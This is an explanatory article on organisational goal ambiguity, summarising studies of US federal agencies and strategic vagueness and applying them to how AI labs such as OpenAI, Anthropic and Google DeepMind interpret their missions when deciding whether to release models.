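# Goal ambiguity inside AI labs and its effect on safety decisions

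## What goal ambiguity is, and what AI labs say their goals are

Goal ambiguity is the extent to which an organisation's goal is open to interpretation. Scholars of public administration developed the idea by studying government agencies, which often have to act on vague laws. It applies equally well to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state that they want AI to benefit humanity, and each must regularly decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. The stated goal does not settle that decision, so people inside the lab have to interpret it while competitors release products and investors wait for revenue.

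A hypothetical but ordinary case shows how much room labs have to interpret their goals. A lab has finished training a model that outperforms everything it currently sells. In safety tests, the model gave some useful help with making a dangerous pathogen, and the experts who read the results disagree about whether that help would let a beginner make progress. A rival plans to launch a comparable model next week.

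Someone who wants to release the model can argue that it will immediately help doctors, students and scientists, and that each month of delay withholds that help. OpenAI has interpreted its mission in a similar way. In *Built for broad benefit*, it says one of its aims is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). A colleague who wants to delay can answer that a few more weeks of testing would deprive humanity of little and might prevent an epidemic. Another may want to cancel the model altogether, since nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. If a rival is about to launch a similar model anyway, holding back prevents little harm, but releasing also adds little benefit.

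Two people who both want to benefit humanity can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose that releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, that three months of further work would remove the risk, and that having the model during those months would save 2,000 lives. The expected loss from releasing now is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives, which is less than the 2,000 lost by waiting. Someone who counts only expected lives would therefore release the model, while someone who gives enough extra weight to catastrophes would wait. The goal of benefiting humanity doesn't specify how much weight catastrophes should get.

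### Four kinds of leeway

The definition above comes from *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005), which splits the concept into four dimensions and measures each from agencies' own documents. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung, 2009) also sets out all four. Lee's (2006) dissertation on political attention to federal agencies links the last three to purposes that goals serve in any organisation: directing employees, evaluating performance and ranking tasks. When a goal serves one of these purposes badly, someone has to supply the missing direction, standard or ranking.

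Mission comprehension ambiguity is the leeway people have in understanding and explaining a mission. In the release case, two managers may explain "benefit humanity" to new staff in different ways that both fit the wording. One may say it means getting useful tools to as many people as possible, and the other that it means getting the world through the arrival of very powerful AI without a disaster.

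Directive ambiguity is leeway in how an organization turns its mission into rules and instructions for action. No lab's mission specifies how much help with a pathogen is too much, so the labs have to write rules. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Agencies face the same task when they must write regulations under a vague statute. A rule reduces this leeway but doesn't remove it. If the rule forbids releasing a model that gives beginners "meaningful" help, the experts in the example will disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

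Evaluative ambiguity is leeway in judging whether the organisation is making progress towards its mission. Suppose the lab releases its model, and a year passes without an attack. The lab can't easily tell whether its safeguards worked or nobody tried. It can count users, but that measures activity, and Chun and Rainey treated reliance on such workload figures, or on subjective ones, as a sign that an agency has trouble measuring its results. For a real example, in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, reports that defenders using its model Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. That number is concrete and more useful than a count of users, but it only counts flaws found, and the benefit to the public depends on how many are then repaired.

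Priority ambiguity is leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first when they conflict. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page describes the company's mission as five "pillars". One is that developers can build and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms", and another is that "democracies hold the lead in AI". The other three concern safety practice across the industry, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. If the rival in the example is a Chinese company, the pillar about democracies is a reason to hurry, while the one about irreversible harm is a reason to wait. The pillars are numbered, but the page gives no rule for resolving such a conflict.

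Some of the uncertainty in the release case is about causes rather than goals. Jung cites an older list by the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, which separates ambiguity of intention (ill-defined or inconsistent objectives) from ambiguity of understanding (nobody knows what causes what). A better experiment might show whether a beginner could use the model's help, but no experiment will settle what the lab should do until it knows, because that depends on the lab's goal. The two kinds of ambiguity are easy to confuse in practice, because someone who disagrees about priorities can respectably say "we need more data" instead.

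### The missions and the companies behind them

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", wording it reached after several revisions. Anthropic's charter commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in the company's incorporation papers that the first version, from 2021, had "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead of "the long-term benefit of humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", alongside the other two.

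The three statements differ in small but relevant ways. OpenAI's names an outcome, which a company could in principle pursue by declining to build something. The other two name an activity, building AI, so cancelling a model fits them slightly less well. But both include the word "responsibly", while OpenAI's doesn't mention safety or care. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted in Fortune (2026), expects this omission to make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety.

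OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), uses Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. The offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

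At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the company restructured in October 2025. The Group makes and releases the models, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require it to hold one back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models". On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published what counts as a safety and security question, so outsiders can't tell which decisions this rule covers and which allow the ordinary balancing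 of interests. The two boards also have nearly the same members, though Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026, sit on the Foundation's board and only observe the Group's.

Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026. A Long-Term Benefit Trust of five trustees, whose special share earns them no money, elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. The trust has a say in nominating the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent. Gadinis writes that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers, so the company's executives, under its board, make the decision on a given model. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same filing more bleakly in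 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust looks to him like a good governance body but not a safety body.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Google's management therefore makes release decisions, and no separate body with a legal duty to the mission oversees them. Google's earlier public promises include its motto "Don't Be Evil", which it printed in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering. Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

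Lévesque doubts that any of this matters much. Training AI is so expensive that every lab depends on investors, and in Lévesque's view all three companies end up favouring money when it conflicts with their mission. If that is right, the same financial pressure would have overridden a clearer mission statement, and ambiguity explains little. Lévesque's figures support the argument, showing that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But all three companies need capital, so they can't show what a lab without that need would do, which makes them a poor test of whether legal form and wording matter. Kolter's two delays also count against the strongest version of the claim, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how long they lasted or what they cost.

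### Why "benefit humanity" has no agreed content

Lawyers and political theorists have long struggled with a similar phrase, "the public interest." *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) observes that the phrase appears in government AI policies and in the missions of leading AI companies, and that this apparent agreement hides a lack of agreement about what it requires. Most people accept that the public interest goes beyond private interests, but there is no universal definition beyond that. The paper cites a description of the concept as an "empty vessel" that each user fills with preferred values.

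"Benefit humanity" is similarly ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether people not yet born count as much as people alive now, and Anthropic's "long-term" only suggests an answer. It also doesn't specify how to add up gains and losses across people. OpenAI's "all of humanity" might mean that every person must end up better off, which hardly any technology achieves, that everyone should get a share of the gains, or only that the total benefit should rise. Asking the public doesn't fully solve this. Cohen and Suzor point out that a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a small group, so a poll of users can show what most people prefer and still miss an interest that everyone shares.

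Cohen and Suzor argue that the disagreement makes procedure more important: who decides what serves the public, how people settle disputes about it, and how those who decide answer for their choices. At present, the companies mostly make these decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may therefore not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

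Yet Cohen and Suzor think people should keep revising the meaning of the public interest as new uses and harms of AI appear. A lab that could never reinterpret its goal would have to keep relying on the guesses it made when it was founded.

### Telling drift from adaptation

Reinterpretation can therefore go well or badly. Mission drift is a gradual move away from the stated purpose, usually towards money, growth or survival. Adaptation is a change of rules or plans that serves the same purpose better in the light of new facts. With a precise goal, observers could often tell the two apart by checking the result against the goal. With a goal as loose as "benefit humanity" they usually can't, because a company can describe nearly any change as a better way of benefiting humanity, and may well believe it. The circumstances of a change are then more informative than the reasons the company gives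 for it. Four questions about those circumstances help in judging the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

- Did new evidence prompt the change? A test result, an incident or a discovery that came before the change, and that bears on the rule in question, points towards adaptation.
- Did the change tighten constraints, or only loosen them? New facts should sometimes show that a lab was too relaxed. A long run of revisions that all make releasing easier is suspicious even if each one looks sensible alone.
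- Did it coincide with a financial interest? This is the weakest of the four, since a lab that is always raising money or launching products will find that almost everything coincides with something. Close timing, such as a rewrite just before a launch that the old rule would have stopped, tells more.
- Could anyone have blocked it? A veto does not make a change right. It does mean that the people who wanted the change had to persuade somebody who could refuse.

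These questions are this reference's own working tool. No study has validated them, and they yield a judgement and not a score.

Suppose the lab in the opening example has a rule that any model giving beginners meaningful help with a pathogen must wait for stronger safeguards. A week before launch, the lab rewrites the rule so that only help with the whole process counts. The rewrite would look like adaptation, even so close to launch, if a new experiment had just shown that partial help is of no use to beginners, and an independent committee with a veto had read the experiment and agreed. Without the experiment and the committee, it would look like drift. If the lab would have launched under the old rule anyway because it was about to run out of money, then its finances explain the launch and the wording of the rule made little difference.

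## US federal agencies: how ambiguity was measured and what it went with

For decades, scholars blamed the failings of government agencies on vague goals before anyone measured how vague the goals were. Researchers who looked for evidence usually asked managers whether their organisation's goals were clear, and government managers rated their goals about as clear as company managers rated theirs. Chun and Rainey note in *Consequences of goal ambiguity in public organizations* (2006) that this surprised experts, who had long assumed that businesses have clearer goals.

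Chun and Rainey measured goal ambiguity from documents rather than by asking managers, who may be poor judges of their own goals. In *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* they scored 115 agencies on mission comprehension, directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity. In a second article they compared the scores with employees' opinions of how well the agencies performed.

### How Chun and Rainey scored the agencies

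The measure of mission comprehension ambiguity was the Gunning Fog index, a readability formula that gives higher scores to text with longer sentences and more long words.

For directive ambiguity they divided the pages of regulations an agency had issued by the pages of law it administered, using the federal codes published in 2000. An agency with 600 pages of regulations under 200 pages of law scores 3. The reasoning is that a vague law forces an agency to write more rules before anyone can apply it. Kenneth Meier, a political scientist, had devised the ratio in 1980 to measure the power of agencies, since officials who fill gaps in a law are in effect making policy. Lee, in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, reports a correlation of only 0.29 between the ratio and another measure of directive ambiguity, based on budget details. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures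 move together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

The ratio can mislead because an agency that never clarifies a vague law writes few rules, which makes its goals look clear. This may happen in practice, since agencies facing more competing demands from interest groups had lower ratios. One explanation Lee gives is that officials sometimes avoid issuing rules because uncertainty leaves them more power. But employees in an agency with a high ratio have plenty of written instructions and may face little ambiguity from day to day.

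The evaluative measure uses the performance plans and reports that agencies must publish under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. Coders marked each indicator in these documents as subjective or objective, and as measuring workload or results. An agency's score is the share of its indicators that are subjective or measure workload. For example, an agency scores 40% if 8 of its 20 indicators count inspections or rely on somebody's impression. Agencies could use subjective indicators only if the White House budget office agreed that nothing better was available, so a high score probably reflects real difficulty in measuring results.

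The measure of evaluative ambiguity held up best when researchers checked it. Two more coders each scored a sample of 20 agencies, and their scores correlated with the originals at 0.91 and 0.97. Among 24 agencies whose plans Congress's audit office had graded for clarity, those with higher evaluative ambiguity tended to have less clear plans (a correlation of 0.52). The Mercatus Center, a university research centre, also tended to give them lower marks for focusing on results (−0.67).

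Priority ambiguity combines two counts, an agency's long-term goals and its annual targets. Chun and Rainey converted each count into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is above or below the average for all agencies, and averaged the two. An agency one standard deviation above average on long-term goals and two above on annual targets scores 1.5. The method doesn't check whether the goals conflict. Ten compatible goals therefore score as more ambiguous than two conflicting ones, although the conflicting ones would be harder to rank.

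### Employees' verdicts on performance

In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) took their performance data from a survey of federal employees in 2000. They used the answers to score each agency separately on managerial effectiveness, customer service orientation, productivity and work quality. They then used regression, which estimates how two things vary together while holding other measured things constant. The table gives the direction of each statistically significant link, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

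| Higher score on | Managerial effectiveness | Customer service orientation | Productivity | Work quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension ambiguity | better | better | no clear link | no clear link |
| Directive ambiguity | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Evaluative ambiguity | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Priority ambiguity | worse | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |

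Eleven of the sixteen possible links were statistically significant. With a conventional 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance, so the pattern is very unlikely to be noise.

The evaluative result deserves the most weight because its measure is the soundest. The directive result is harder to interpret. Agencies with many pages of rules per page of law got worse ratings, but employees might resent the rules themselves more than any vagueness in the law. *The Effects of Goal Ambiguity on Bureaucratic Culture in Public Organizations* (Chun) gives some support to this reading. In a sample of 25,814 officials, directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity were all associated with more perceived red tape, and directive and priority ambiguity were also associated with a sense that decisions were centralised. The two explanations are compatible, since a vague law may lead to many rules,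 which then slow everyone down.

### Why the readability result doesn't clear vague missions

Agencies with harder-to-read missions scored better on managerial effectiveness and customer service. It is tempting to conclude that a vague mission does no harm, but the formula for the Fog index shows why this doesn't follow:

Fog index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

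OpenAI's mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", has 10 words, and 5 of them are long (artificial, general, intelligence, benefits and humanity), so it scores 0.4 × (10 + 50) = 24. People usually read the score as the years of schooling a reader needs, and 24 years is more than most people with doctorates have.

If OpenAI replaced "artificial general intelligence" with "AI", the mission would have 8 words, 2 of them long, and the score would fall to 0.4 × (8 + 25) = 13.2. But the mission would be vaguer, since "AI" covers everything from spam filters to superintelligence. Google's old motto "Don't Be Evil" has three short words and scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, though it is at least as open to interpretation. A precise goal can score much higher. Jung cites a federal grants programme that measured the "average time from receipt of full grant applications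 from States to disposition" and set a target of 30 days. It is easy to check whether the programme met that target, but the wording scores 14.8.

The index measures how hard a sentence is to read, but a sentence can be easy to read and still be vague. We therefore can't use the positive result to judge whether vague missions are harmless. It is unclear why agencies with harder-to-read mission statements did better. Expert agencies may use longer words and also be better run, but Chun and Rainey had already controlled for the share of professional staff.

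*Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector* instead used a 2005 survey of federal staff to measure mission comprehension ambiguity, and found that greater ambiguity went with lower job satisfaction. This measure is closer to the definition of goal ambiguity, which concerns how people understand and explain a mission. Its weakness is that people who dislike their jobs may be more likely to call the mission unclear.

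### Programmes with missing targets

Jung then studied the programmes that agencies run, using official grades rather than employees' opinions. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office assessed federal programmes with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). The office's examiners answered mostly yes-or-no questions about each programme's design, planning, management and results, and turned the answers into scores from 0 to 100. Results made up half of the overall score, design and management 20% each, and planning 10%.

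Jung used the goals listed in these assessments to build three new measures for 767 programmes:

- Target ambiguity is the share of goals without a concrete target. A programme supporting Howard University, for example, listed the number of full-time students as a goal but gave no figure to aim for.
- Time ambiguity is the share of goals listed as both annual and long-term, with no steps leading from one to the other.
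- Evaluation ambiguity is the share of measures that track output instead of outcomes. A job training programme can count the people who finish the course (output) or those who find work within a year (outcome).

On average, 31% of a programme's goals had no concrete target, and 48% of its measures tracked output. Jung took the ambiguity measures from the 2006 assessments and the performance scores from 2007. Each standardised coefficient in the next table is the change in a score, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in ambiguity.

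| Kind of ambiguity | Design | Planning | Management | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −0.126 | −0.218 | −0.159 | −0.247 | −0.296 |
| Time | −0.093 | −0.006 | −0.068 | −0.047 | −0.076 |
| Evaluation | −0.087 | −0.103 | −0.061 | −0.115 | −0.117 |

Of the three kinds of ambiguity Jung studied, only target ambiguity has a strong link to every aspect of performance. The coefficients for time ambiguity on planning and results are not statistically significant, and those for time and evaluation ambiguity on management are significant only at the lenient 10% level. These results don't fully support Jung's conclusion that all three kinds harm every aspect of performance.

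The associations were moderate. For a typical programme, a rise of one standard deviation in target ambiguity (33 percentage points more goals without a target) went with a fall in the overall score from about 69 to 62. A rise of one standard deviation in evaluation ambiguity went with a fall of two or three points. Jung ran the regressions on a transformed scale, and these figures are the estimates converted back into points. Jung later published the programme-level work in a journal as *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (2014).

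Part of the link between targets and scores comes from the questionnaire itself. One planning question is whether the programme has "ambitious targets and timeframes" for its long-term measures, so a programme without targets loses points by definition. The results section covers whether the programme has achieved its annual goals and made progress towards its long-term ones, which is hard to prove without targets. Jung considers the objection that the tool favours programmes whose goals are easy to state, and replies that specific targets also make failure easier to spot. That is a fair point about honest targets, but a manager who knows the budget office is watching can choose easy ones.

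Programmes assessed in later years scored better on design, planning and management, but not on results. Jung suggests that managers may have become better at preparing their reports without becoming better at showing results.

Jung's study of 97 agencies measures performance by achievement rate instead of the examiners' grades. The rate is a programme's actual result divided by its target, averaged over all of an agency's programmes. The average agency's rate was 97%, and the highest was 125%. An agency with 40% of its goals lacking targets had a rate about 3 percentage points lower than an otherwise similar agency with 20% (coefficient −0.152). The coefficients for evaluation ambiguity and time ambiguity were −0.130 and −0.108, though the one for time ambiguity was again significant only at the 10% level. This measure also depends on targets. It can't be calculated without them, and an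 agency that sets itself modest ones will look successful.

OMB Watch, a nonprofit that monitored the budget office, questioned whether PART graded programmes consistently and measured the right outcomes. Democrats in Congress suspected the Republican administration of marking down programmes that Democrats favoured. Jung found no strong link between scores and the party associated with a programme. According to another study that Jung cites, programmes run by career civil servants got better grades than those run by political appointees, which is the opposite of what political favouritism would produce. The built-in links between targets and grades seem to me a more serious problem than the alleged partisanship, and they affect Jung's largest coefficients most.

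### From unclear goals to unclear jobs

If vague goals affect performance, they presumably do so through the people who have to act on them. A national survey of managers in state human service agencies found one possible route. Certain kinds of political influence went with vaguer organisational goals, and vaguer goals went with role ambiguity, meaning managers were less sure what their jobs required. Part of the effect was direct, and part came through the organisation's structure. Jung's review of earlier research links role ambiguity to psychological strain, lower job satisfaction and a greater wish to leave.

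The same managers described both their organisation's goals and their own roles, so a generally discontented manager could have called both unclear. Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, avoided this problem by measuring ambiguity from the PART documents and motivation from a separate employee survey. In agencies with more ambiguous goals, employees were less likely to say that their duty as public employees motivated them to do a good job.

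A crisis may make matters worse. Jeong and Song, in *Navigating Ambiguity in Crisis* (2025), used surveys of South Korean public employees from 2019 and 2020, with 6,552 respondents, to compare the link between goal ambiguity and performance before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. They used a moderated regression, which in its simplest form is:

performance = a + b × ambiguity + c × crisis + d × (ambiguity × crisis)

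"Crisis" is 0 before the pandemic and 1 during it. The last term lets the link between ambiguity and performance be stronger or weaker in a crisis. With invented values of b = −0.2 and d = −0.1, each extra point of ambiguity would go with performance 0.2 points lower in a normal year and 0.3 points lower in a crisis. Jeong and Song found that the pandemic intensified the negative link. But the pandemic hit the whole country, so they had no unaffected group for comparison, and anything else that changed between 2019 and 2020 could have contributed.

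### Does ambiguity cause the poor performance?

All of these studies report correlations, and other factors, such as the difficulty of the work, probably explain some of them. Chun and Rainey found that agencies dealing with more complex policy problems had more directive and evaluative ambiguity. When nobody knows what causes a problem, legislators can't write precise instructions and agencies can't easily say what success would look like. Such problems are also harder to solve. An agency could therefore have vague goals and poor results because its work is hard, in which case clearer wording would change little.

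Political attention is another possible explanation. Lee measured how much attention Congress, the president and the media paid to the same 115 agencies. Agencies that received more attention from any of the three had more evaluative and priority ambiguity. Lee argues that members of Congress want different things and no one settles their differences, so agencies collect extra tasks and find it safer to show that they followed procedure than to commit to an outcome. Constant intervention could also damage performance directly.

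Poor performance might also cause ambiguity, since a well-run programme has the time and skill to set clear targets, while a failing one has a reason to avoid them. One chapter of Jung's dissertation supports this. It finds that programmes with higher "management capacity", which is calculated partly from their results scores, had less target and time ambiguity. The next chapter treats ambiguity as a cause of results. Both could be true, but the one-year gap between the two sets of data can't separate the two effects, because a programme that was weak in 2006 was probably still weak in 2007. The study of 97 agencies controls for management capacity and still finds the link with ambiguity, which somewhat supports Jung's interpretation that ambiguity affects results.

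Psychologists have better evidence about causes, though on a smaller scale. People who accept specific, difficult goals generally perform better than people told to do their best. That makes it plausible that unclear goals do some harm in agencies too, but it doesn't show how much. Precise goals also have drawbacks. Jung rejects the idea that clarification is a "panacea" and warns against specifying goals too early.

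Chun and Rainey's performance measures are also limited because they come from employees, who can tell whether their managers are competent but may not know whether the agency serves the public well. The ambiguity scores came from documents, so an employee's mood could not affect both measures. Even so, the second article links ambiguity only to lower opinions of performance, not to lower performance itself.

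None of the four scores measures safety. An agency could answer the public promptly and work productively while heading for a once-in-thirty-years disaster. For an AI lab, the scores could also mislead, because a lab that released models quickly and pleased its customers would do well on productivity and customer service even if it had cut its safety tests short. Agencies with explicit safety duties, such as NASA, are a closer comparison, but the evidence on them comes from investigations of single accidents, not large samples.

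### Which findings could apply to an AI lab

Nobody has applied these document-based measures to AI labs. Federal agencies don't have competitors that might launch the same product next week, and they usually can't go bankrupt. The surveys that found no difference between government and company managers give no reason to think companies are immune to unclear goals, but they can't show that the effects are the same. Whether a finding about agencies applies to AI labs therefore depends on whether the mechanism behind it requires something specific to government.

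The comparison with AI labs is strongest for evaluative ambiguity, because it comes from the nature of the task. Chun and Rainey found more evaluative ambiguity in regulatory agencies, whose goals, such as protecting workers' health, are hard to observe or count. A lab's safety staff have a similar job, since nobody can count the attacks they prevented. This very likely makes their work harder to judge and to defend against colleagues who can point to revenue.

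Chun and Rainey found that agencies with a larger share of government funding had more directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity. Agencies that earned more from sales and fees had less, presumably because income gives managers a plain measure of success. AI labs also have income as a measure, but it tracks their commercial goal, so a lab could know exactly how well its business is doing while having only a rough idea of whether it is benefiting humanity. This is an inference from the findings, since no study of agencies tested what happens when one goal is much easier to measure than another.

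Role ambiguity should also carry over to AI labs, since managers in any organisation can be unsure of their authority. If a lab's policy is that the head of safety "reviews" each launch, that person may not know whether they can stop a dangerous release or only advise against it. The lab can fix this without clarifying its mission, by stating who can block a launch and who can overrule them.

Jung's finding on targets applies more loosely to AI labs. A safety framework that lists a danger but doesn't specify what test result would count as reaching it resembles a programme goal with no target, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the lab has met its commitments. But the evidence that targets improve real outcomes is weak, because the grading gave programmes so much credit for having them. PART scores also rose without a matching rise in results, and the same could happen at a lab if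 it improves its safety documents faster than it makes its work safer.

The directive measure does not work for a lab. OpenAI's mission is ten words long, so any rulebook would give it a very high ratio of rules to mission. Congress also writes an agency's statute and can amend it if the agency's rules stray too far, whereas a lab's leaders often help write both the mission and the rules. The priority measure would count Anthropic's five "pillars" as few goals, although two of them can support opposite decisions about the same launch.

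Some agencies have features that insulate them from politicians, such as a governing board, fixed terms for their leaders or required qualifications. Lee found that each of these three weakened the link between attention from Congress and priority ambiguity, but none weakened the link with attention from the president. The boards and trusts that are supposed to protect an AI lab's mission face pressure from investors, employees and founders, and a structure that holds off one of these groups may likewise do little about the others.

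## Evidence that vague goals can help and precise goals can harm

Most of the agency studies link ambiguous goals with worse performance, but they don't separate organisations that are stuck with a vague goal from those that keep one on purpose. Strategic ambiguity is vagueness that an organisation keeps because it is useful. Research on it goes back to 1984, when the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is the wrong standard for judging communication in organisations. He reasoned that their members have several, often conflicting goals and can communicate effectively without being as clear as possible.

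Eisenberg described one benefit of vagueness as "unified diversity", in which people support the same statement while understanding it differently. Suppose a new AI lab wants to hire an engineer who hopes to cure diseases and another who fears a catastrophe. Both can support the goal "benefit humanity". If the founders had specified how many months they would delay to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, one of the two would probably not have joined.

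Strategic ambiguity also makes change easier. In an article summarised by Social Science Space (2012), Dennis Gioia, Rajiv Nag and Kevin Corley argue that a vague vision lets people feel that their local goals fit the organisation's larger ones, so they resist less when leaders start a major change.

The last effect Eisenberg describes is that ambiguity preserves privileged positions and strengthens whatever listeners already think of the speaker. Employees who trust a chief executive will tend to read a vague promise generously, and the executive can later interpret it to suit themselves. This helps the executive but not people who hoped the mission would restrain those in charge.

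### Why coalitions choose vague wording

Legislators often need votes from people who want different things from the same law. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016), a study of Greek higher education, explains that such coalitions need ambiguity so that each supporter can declare victory. The people who implement the law then have to decide what it means.

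They draw on a model that the political scientist Richard Matland published in 1995. Matland sorted policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause, and gave each combination a name:

| | Clear policy | Ambiguous policy |
|---|---|---|
| Little conflict | Administrative: officials carry it out, and checking compliance is fairly easy | Experimental: results vary with the people involved |
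| Much conflict | Political: the side with more power decides | Symbolic: the strongest local coalition decides |

A mission like "benefit humanity" is highly ambiguous in Matland's model. When a lab's safety and product staff broadly agree, they can use that ambiguity to experiment and learn. If they disagree about a launch, the mission can't settle the argument, and the model predicts that the side with more allies inside the lab will win. Vagueness could therefore help a lab recruit both groups but later leave the weaker one without a rule to appeal to. Matland built the model from a review of earlier research, so it organises cases but doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

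### A business school that wanted to be international

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed a British business school, which they call BizEd, for about three years as it pursued the vague goal of becoming more international. The researchers conducted 34 interviews with members of the committee responsible, observed ten meetings and read the school's documents.

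In 2002 an accreditation agency withheld full accreditation from BizEd, partly because it saw too little evidence of internationalisation in the teaching. It planned to return in 2005. The committee could agree on little beyond the need to satisfy the agency, and one member said, "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school".

Each group at BizEd preferred a definition of "international" that suited it. Senior academics thought publishing in international journals already made the school international, so they had no reason to change. Junior academics liked the school's reputation but wanted to protect their research time. Administrators favoured exchanges with foreign schools, which would have expanded their jobs. Senior managers cared most about prestige and saw accreditation as proof of it.

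Jarzabkowski and colleagues sorted what people said into four "rhetorical positions". A position is "situated" if the speaker puts their own group's interests first and "accommodative" if the speaker makes room for others. It is "narrow" if the speaker gives the goal one meaning and "wide" if the speaker recognises several.

| Position | How the speaker treats the goal | Effect on joint action |
|---|---|---|
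| Situated-narrow | Defines it to suit their own group and ignores other definitions | None: each group carries on with its own work |
| Situated-wide | Acknowledges other definitions but calls them less valid | Harmful: gives people grounds to resist |
| Accommodative-wide | Defines it so broadly that everybody's work counts | None: people agree but commit to nothing |
| Accommodative-narrow | Accepts one specific meaning as the shared priority for now | Helpful: people act together for a while |

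The groups never agreed on one definition. They held all four positions throughout the study, and people sometimes moved between them in a single conversation. Managers also proposed extra pay for international teaching, but this offended some academics, and in 2005 a manager complained that "you could almost throw money at people" without effect.

The groups did cooperate on the agency's return visit. Managers gave staff a "hymn sheet" of points to learn and held rehearsals. Academics who had resisted the agency's definition of "international" took part anyway, because they thought accreditation would help the school and knew they could return to their own priorities afterwards. BizEd won full accreditation, then turned its attention to the next national assessment of research, which suited the academics better.

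Jarzabkowski and colleagues conclude that ambiguity made this cooperation possible, since nobody had to give up their own view of the goal. That is plausible, but the staff acted together only after managers had temporarily replaced the vague goal with the precise goal of passing the visit in 2005. An outside body had set the standard and the deadline. The study didn't compare BizEd with a school that had a clear goal from the start, so it can't show that BizEd did better by being vague.

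It is also unclear how international the school became. BizEd worked on partnerships with foreign schools, but managers were still struggling to expand teaching exchanges in 2005. During rehearsals, a coach told academics who talked about their research to say more about teaching. Jarzabkowski and colleagues themselves call the staff's performance "ceremonial". If an AI lab's staff united to pass an outside safety review, it would be similarly unclear whether the model had become safer, because passing the review may require different work.

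### What organisations gain from vagueness

A single school can't show whether the pattern is common. In *Strategic ambiguity*, Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 empirical studies of organisations that communicated vaguely on purpose. They searched six databases for peer-reviewed articles in English from 1984 onwards, and excluded articles in lower-ranked journals and those on other kinds of ambiguity, such as gaps in contracts. Screening reduced the sample from 557 articles to 22, though the paper's text and flow diagram give slightly different intermediate counts.

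They found four aims that organisations pursue through ambiguity. The table gives one of their examples for each.

| Aim | Example | Early benefit | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration and engagement | Middle managers at a company called GenCo adapted a vague strategy to their departments | More cooperation | Departments carried out the strategy inconsistently |
| Flexibility and adaptability | Leaders of a hospital merger left their plans vague | Less conflict | Frustration over who would get which resources |
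| Control and influence | The International Monetary Fund kept its exchange-rate policy vague in the 1990s | Member states appeared united | Coordination broke down during currency crises |
| Reputation and legal protection | The restaurant chain Jack in the Box made vague statements about an E. coli outbreak in 1993 | Less immediate legal liability | Media attention forced it to communicate more clearly |

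The first two aims support the case for vague missions. New Zealand's main science funder left its guidelines open so that research institutes could work out for themselves how to serve national economic priorities. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of the funder, argues that this openness can encourage a variety of creative responses. Leaving goals open makes sense when the people doing the work know more than those setting the goal, which is often true in AI research. But some universities resisted the reforms because they feared for their academic freedom.

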